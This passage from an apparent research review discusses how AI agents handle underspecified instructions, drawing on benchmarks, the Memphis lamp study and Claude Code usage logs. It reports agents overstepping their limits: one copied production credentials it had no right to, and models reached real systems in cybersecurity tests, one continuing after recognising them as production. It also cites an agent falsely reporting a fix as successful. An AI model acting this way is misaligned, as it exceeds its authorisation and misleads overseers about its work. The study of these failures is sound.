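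Under the audit's rules, the agent may use the colleague's token only if the user named it and told the agent to use it, or if the colleague is part of the conversation and offers it. The agent may also use a shared service account that the user had already pointed it to for this purpose. "Do whatever it takes" does not count as permission. That seems right, since the user is expressing urgency, which doesn't entitle the agent to act under a colleague's identity.

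*SNARE* (2026) reports one sandboxed run in which a coding agent opened a file outside its scope and copied production connection details into its output, although it had no permission to access production credentials.

Giving an agent false information about its limits can be as harmful as giving it none. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth later, in transcripts the search had missed. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the test prompts described a simulated environment with no internet access. A misunderstanding with a partner had left the internet connection open, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

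The models responded differently to signs that the prompt was wrong. According to SecurityBrief, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached production systems and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it had, but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that the system was real and stopped. All three started from the same reasonable assumption, so the prompt can't explain why only one stopped. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models, which were absent from these tests, would have blocked the attacks.

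### When an agent should use its initiative

Training an agent to stop and ask at every gap in its instructions would lose much of the benefit of delegating work. A developer who asks for a program that reads files from one folder shouldn't have to add that it must not let strangers read the rest of the disk. A competent colleague would know that, and would also choose the name of a temporary file without asking. Some of the omissions that Pu and colleagues tested were harmless for this reason.

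It is hard to separate such assumptions from actions the user didn't authorise. The most important factors are whether the user can undo the action, who owns what it affects, and whether the agent says what it assumed.

The damage from a wrong guess depends on whether the action can be undone. In UnderSpecBench, only 8.6% of actions on the vaguest targets were safe successes. At that rate, acting is better than doing nothing only if the value of success is at least about 11 times the damage from an overstep. With a named target, acting is better as long as the damage is less than about twice the value of success. An agent can reduce the damage itself, for example by archiving a branch before deleting it.

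An agent needs authority to act on what someone else owns, however likely its guess is to be right. Submitting code under a colleague's name is easy to undo and may please the user, but it is still an overstep because the colleague never agreed to it and the records now wrongly show that they submitted the code. If the user owns both spreadsheets in a folder, the agent can choose the more recent one for a draft report without overstepping.

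When an agent states its assumptions, the user can catch a wrong one while it is still easy to fix. A note such as "I used the March file because it was the newest" takes a few seconds to read. But telling the user afterwards can't restore a deleted database or give the agent permission it didn't have. UnderSpecBench measures how often agents overstep without recording whether they told the user. The researchers classified an agent's final message only if it had taken no action, so an agent that named the branch it had chosen to delete scored the same as one that wrote only "done".

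Agents often don't know whether a backup exists or who owns a file, but many of these facts are easy to look up. An agent can check who created a branch, for example, without involving the user. If the check doesn't settle the matter and the action is hard to undo or affects someone else's property, the agent has a specific question to ask and a good reason to wait for the answer.

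## Real work with partial human guidance

In most of the experiments so far, researchers started with a complete task description and removed some of the information. Real jobs rarely have a complete description. Someone gives the agent a goal and a few facts, and the people around it supply more as the work goes on.

In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two workers in Cairo over chat to build as many USB desk lamps from components as it could. It built two lamps, with a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds and five shifts of three to four hours. It could also email shops, search the web and have a voice agent make phone calls.

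### Two lamps in five shifts

The agent had a working lamp by the third shift. One shop sold a small 12-volt light, a socket and a cable that raises the voltage of a USB port. A technician next door joined the parts for 50 pounds, and a folding phone stand for 180 pounds held the light over the desk.

The agent needed more stands to make more lamps. The shop had five, but the agent had bought only one and never went back for the others. It also turned down sheets of card that could have been made into stands. It sent the parts for six more lights to a technician 75 minutes away, and about two thirds of the money the workers reported spending went on rides and a courier.

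The agent depended on the workers for nearly everything it knew. It contacted businesses about 60 times by phone and email without getting a usable price, partly because its email and phone tools worked badly. The workers also didn't always tell the agent what it needed to know. Each spending request reserved money until a worker reported the payment or cancelled the request, and 17 of the 33 requests were still open on the last afternoon. As a result, the agent saw only about 100 pounds available, although the payments the workers had reported came to less than half the budget.

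### A note from a predecessor

Ahmed and Khalil then turned the first two shifts into a simulation. A second copy of GPT-6.1 Sol plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city, using the real chats and a file of facts, such as what each shop has in stock. Setbacks occur about as often as they did in the real attempt. The five versions of the city, called seeds, share the facts the workers observed but differ in details nobody checked, such as the stock of other shops.

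In half of the runs, the agent also received a one-page note of the kind a previous manager might leave. It contained three sorts of help:

- where to find things: the district with the electronics shops, the cable that lets a 12-volt light run from a USB port, and the fact that shop staff usually know an electrician but say so only in person;
- what things cost: a ride across the city often costs more than a stand and takes up to twice as long as the app predicts;
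- what earlier managers did wrong: they rejected good stands as too expensive, used the first shift only to look around, ordered the wiring too late and left late for the delivery.

The table shows how many acceptable lamps GPT-6.1 Sol delivered on each seed, with one run per cell.

| Seed | Without the note | With the note | Main problem without the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 10 | Used ready-made light strips and stopped looking when the first shops ran out |
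| 11 | 0 | 7 | Ordered the wiring on the last afternoon and missed the deadline by two minutes |
| 12 | 0 | 9 | Rejected the stands and strapped lights to water bottles |
| 13 | 1 | 13 | Found one light strip and stopped looking |
| 14 | 0 | 7 | Rejected a stand and wrapped a light strip around a bottle |
| **Average** | **1.0** | **9.2** | |

Each condition had only five runs, but the gap is too large and consistent to be luck. GPT-6.1 Sol also did better with the note on every seed in two earlier rounds, which used older versions of the simulator.

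Only part of the gain came from facts the agent lacked. On seeds 12 and 14, the agent could have bought suitable stands on the first day but turned them down because it compared their price with that of an electrical part rather than with the whole budget. Asking the workers questions wouldn't have helped, since the agent didn't think it was missing anything. On seed 11, it had found the right parts and the technician but ordered too late. Missing facts explain more of the failures on seeds 10 and 13, where the agent never worked out how to use the 12-volt lights. The gain of 8.2 lamps therefore measures the combined effect of facts and advice.

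### The same note with another model

Claude Opus 5.5 gained much less from the note. Over three runs per seed, its average rose from 2.2 lamps to 4.6. It did better with the note on three seeds, equally well on one and slightly worse on another. In the first of its three rounds, the note made no difference to the average.

In 22 of the 27 runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 delivered fewer than nine lamps, the main problem was too few stands. The note includes a warning that stands are scarce but doesn't list the other districts that sell them, and the agent usually searched only two or three districts. In one run with the note, the agent built 13 lamps around a light of unknown voltage without first testing a sample, and none of them counted.

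Ahmed and Khalil revised the note twice based on runs with GPT-6.1 Sol, and the last revision added advice about that model's mistakes. The note is therefore closer to feedback on an employee's past errors than to an ordinary handover note. The two models also ran in different harnesses, so the note may not be the only reason for the difference.

The simulation also favours the plan in the note. The simulated technicians who wired the lights in GPT-6.1 Sol's final runs were never late, while the real ones missed three of five promised times. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that two-hour delays on the day of collection would mean 1.2 to 2.3 fewer lamps per run, which would still leave most of the gain. A harder problem is that GPT-6.1 Sol manages the work, simulates the city and grades the lamps. Nobody has tried the note with real workers, and there is no evidence yet that scores in the simulation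 predict results in Cairo.

### How often coding agents ask

Much larger records exist for programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It draws on 500,000 interruptions by users and 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is the agent's work after one message from the user. A model sorted the reasons users interrupted and the reasons Claude Code stopped on its own, and the table gives the five most common of each.

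| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials, tokens or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
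| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Missing logins are evidently a routine problem, since they account for about one in eight of the times an agent stops. Unclear goals and uncertain permission are about as common. These shares exclude cases where the agent guesses or finds another way in instead of stopping.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Inexperienced users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for inexperienced users. Experienced users seem to give less guidance before each action and more when something goes wrong.

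For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted in 4.5%. Users also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken.

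Anthropic found that Claude Code asks questions more often than users interrupt it, while Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. The developers who share their logs may work differently from other users, and the two research teams may count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues' example of a question is a call to a special tool for asking the user. If they counted only such calls, they missed questions the agent asked in ordinary replies, and their 3% figure is too low.

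The 46% can't be read as the share of requests that lacked information. In one published example, the user pointed out that the agent had overlooked an available data field, which it could have found by itself. In another, the agent reported a successful fix, but the feature was still broken. A language model assigned these labels, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking them at face value.

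Users were especially likely to interrupt when the agent had finished a plan and was about to carry it out. Calls at that point made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. A person reading the plan may notice something they left out of their request. Some of the effect may come from how the software records a rejected plan.

### What the logs leave out

Logs don't include the same job both with and without a missing fact, so they can't show whether an agent that a developer corrected would have succeeded with full information. The agent might still have made the same mistake, as GPT-6.1 Sol did with the stands it had been offered.

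Logs also don't show gaps that nobody noticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 sessions and describes each case in which an agent departed from the developer's wishes, including the correction and the time lost. Every case needs a quotation from the conversation as evidence, so if the agent opened a private file and the developer never found out, there may be nothing to quote. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) sorts 380 developer prompts by the context and constraints they contain, but finding what the developers left out requires knowing what they wanted.

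The worst sessions may be missing from *SWE-chat*, because developers publish the logs along with their code, and a session they abandoned leaves no record. The average success rating is 73 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would be 59 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero.

Clarifying questions may make people check a model's work less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), 180 participants reviewed text from a language model, some of which contained errors. For half the participants, the model had first asked clarifying questions. These participants agreed with 66% of the faulty responses, compared with 57% in the other group, and named the error in 30% of cases, compared with 38%. They also sent follow-up requests in 40% of trials, compared with 54%. Chance could explain the differences in agreement and in naming errors. If questions do have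 this effect, fewer corrections in a log could mean either better work or less scrutiny.

### Guidance that arrives in pieces

Even when a user eventually supplies all the necessary information, the agent may do worse than if it had received it at the start. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into small pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the model has to work out how much profit Josh made on a house. In the split version, the user first asks only about the profit, then adds the purchase price, the repairs and the rise in value in later messages.

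Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. They used about 100 instructions for each kind of task, with ten runs for each instruction. A simulated user revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation, for example as the answer to a question. The researchers didn't tell the models that more information would follow.

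Every model did much worse on average when the information arrived in pieces, but the paper's figures for the size of the drop differ. It reports an average performance of 90% with complete instructions and 65% with split ones. Its main table shows a larger drop, from about 84% to 49%, averaged across the 15 models on the four kinds of task with right-or-wrong answers. The paper also gives an average relative drop of 39% across all six kinds of task, while a fall from 90% to 65% is a relative drop of only 28%.

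In a comparison condition, the models received all the pieces together as a list and kept 95% of their performance with the original instructions. This rules out the simplest explanation, that splitting the instructions lost information. The scoring also favoured the split version, because a model could try an answer at each turn and got credit for the best one.

Laban and colleagues attribute the loss to models answering too early. A model fills in the missing details with assumptions, writes a full solution, and then builds on that solution when the real details arrive. Results also became much less consistent, with the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubling.

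When the user restated everything so far in each message, performance rose by 15–20% but stayed lower than with complete instructions. Warning the models that the conversation would probably be incomplete raised performance by about one percentage point. The researchers advise users to collect all their requirements into one message and start a new conversation, which also removes the earlier wrong attempts.

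This may partly explain why agents that could question simulated users still did worse than agents with complete instructions. But Laban and colleagues tested short conversations, mostly under 8,000 tokens. The models wrote code or tool calls but didn't work through long tasks in which a failed command might expose a bad assumption.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) comes closer to real work with partial human guidance by having coding agents build new software for a client who has left out some requirements. Agents either asked all their questions before they started coding or could keep asking as they worked. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when agents asked all their questions first, and seven succeeded only when agents could keep asking. With the other model, the counts were 29 and three. Agents that could keep asking also ended up with less accurate answers about the requirements, so they may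 have both asked worse questions and struggled to change existing code.

Later tests have also found that models perform worse when instructions arrive in pieces over a conversation. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their performance in this setting. Both models were in the original study, so this confirms the finding but doesn't show whether newer models have improved.

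Training can remove much of the loss, at least for a small model. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to wait until it has all the pieces, then respond as it would to a single complete prompt. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. A model trained this way still needs some sign that the last piece has arrived, which real users may not give.

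### Telling people what to include

If late information is worth less, it makes sense to help people write better initial requests. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, generate checklists for this purpose with a program that writes a guideline for one kind of task, tests prompts written with it, and revises it based on the results. A prompt that follows the guideline for short programming tasks includes the function names, the order of the inputs, what the program should return, whether it may change its inputs, and a few examples of tricky cases.

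The main result is a gain of "15.5 to 81.7% on average", measured in percentage points. Each end of the range is the gain on one benchmark. The next table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini, with the last column calculated from the differences in the paper.

| Task | Original incomplete request | Rewritten without a guideline | Rewritten with a guideline | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
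| School arithmetic | 1.1% | 8.9% | 90.6% | 96.4% |
| Other mathematics | 24.8% | 54.6% | 89.1% | 94.1% |
| Short programs | 33.9% | 49.7% | 87.6% | 77.0% |
| Medical questions | 87.7% | 74.9% | 90.4% | 98.6% |

Each gain is the third column of results minus the second. The choice of baseline matters most for the medical questions, where rewriting without a guideline made the requests worse. Requests rewritten with the guideline scored 15.5 points higher than those rewritten without it, but only 2.7 points higher than the originals. With the other model, Qwen3 32B, the gains ranged from about 10 to 71 points.

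A language model, not real users, wrote all of these prompts. It could see the correct answer, which stood in for what the user knows. Richter and colleagues rejected prompts that copied too much of the answer, but they acknowledge that their check can miss a paraphrased answer. On the programming tasks, prompts written with the guideline did better than the complete requests. The guideline may have produced clearer descriptions than the originals, or the model may have included part of the solution in the prompts.

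The experiment therefore suggests how much a guideline could help someone who knows every relevant detail and follows the advice. A real manager may not know the details, may skip half the checklist, or may spend longer filling it in than they would correcting a draft.

The model can also use a guideline as a list of things to ask about. After up to ten turns, this improved results by about 33 points on the programming tasks and 14 on the arithmetic ones. The arithmetic gain is far smaller than the 82 points from rewriting the prompts. The baselines differ, but part of the gap is probably because the model has to recognise what information is missing and get it by asking questions, while the prompt writer already has it.

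People may not need a long checklist for every job. *RealSWE* (2026) examined which details matter most in short, realistic requests to coding agents. It advises users to state how the program should behave when they request a repair, and to explain why someone wants a new feature when they request one. It also notes that users may omit these details because they haven't decided on them. Reminding those users to write them down isn't enough, and the agent may have to suggest an answer for them to accept or correct.
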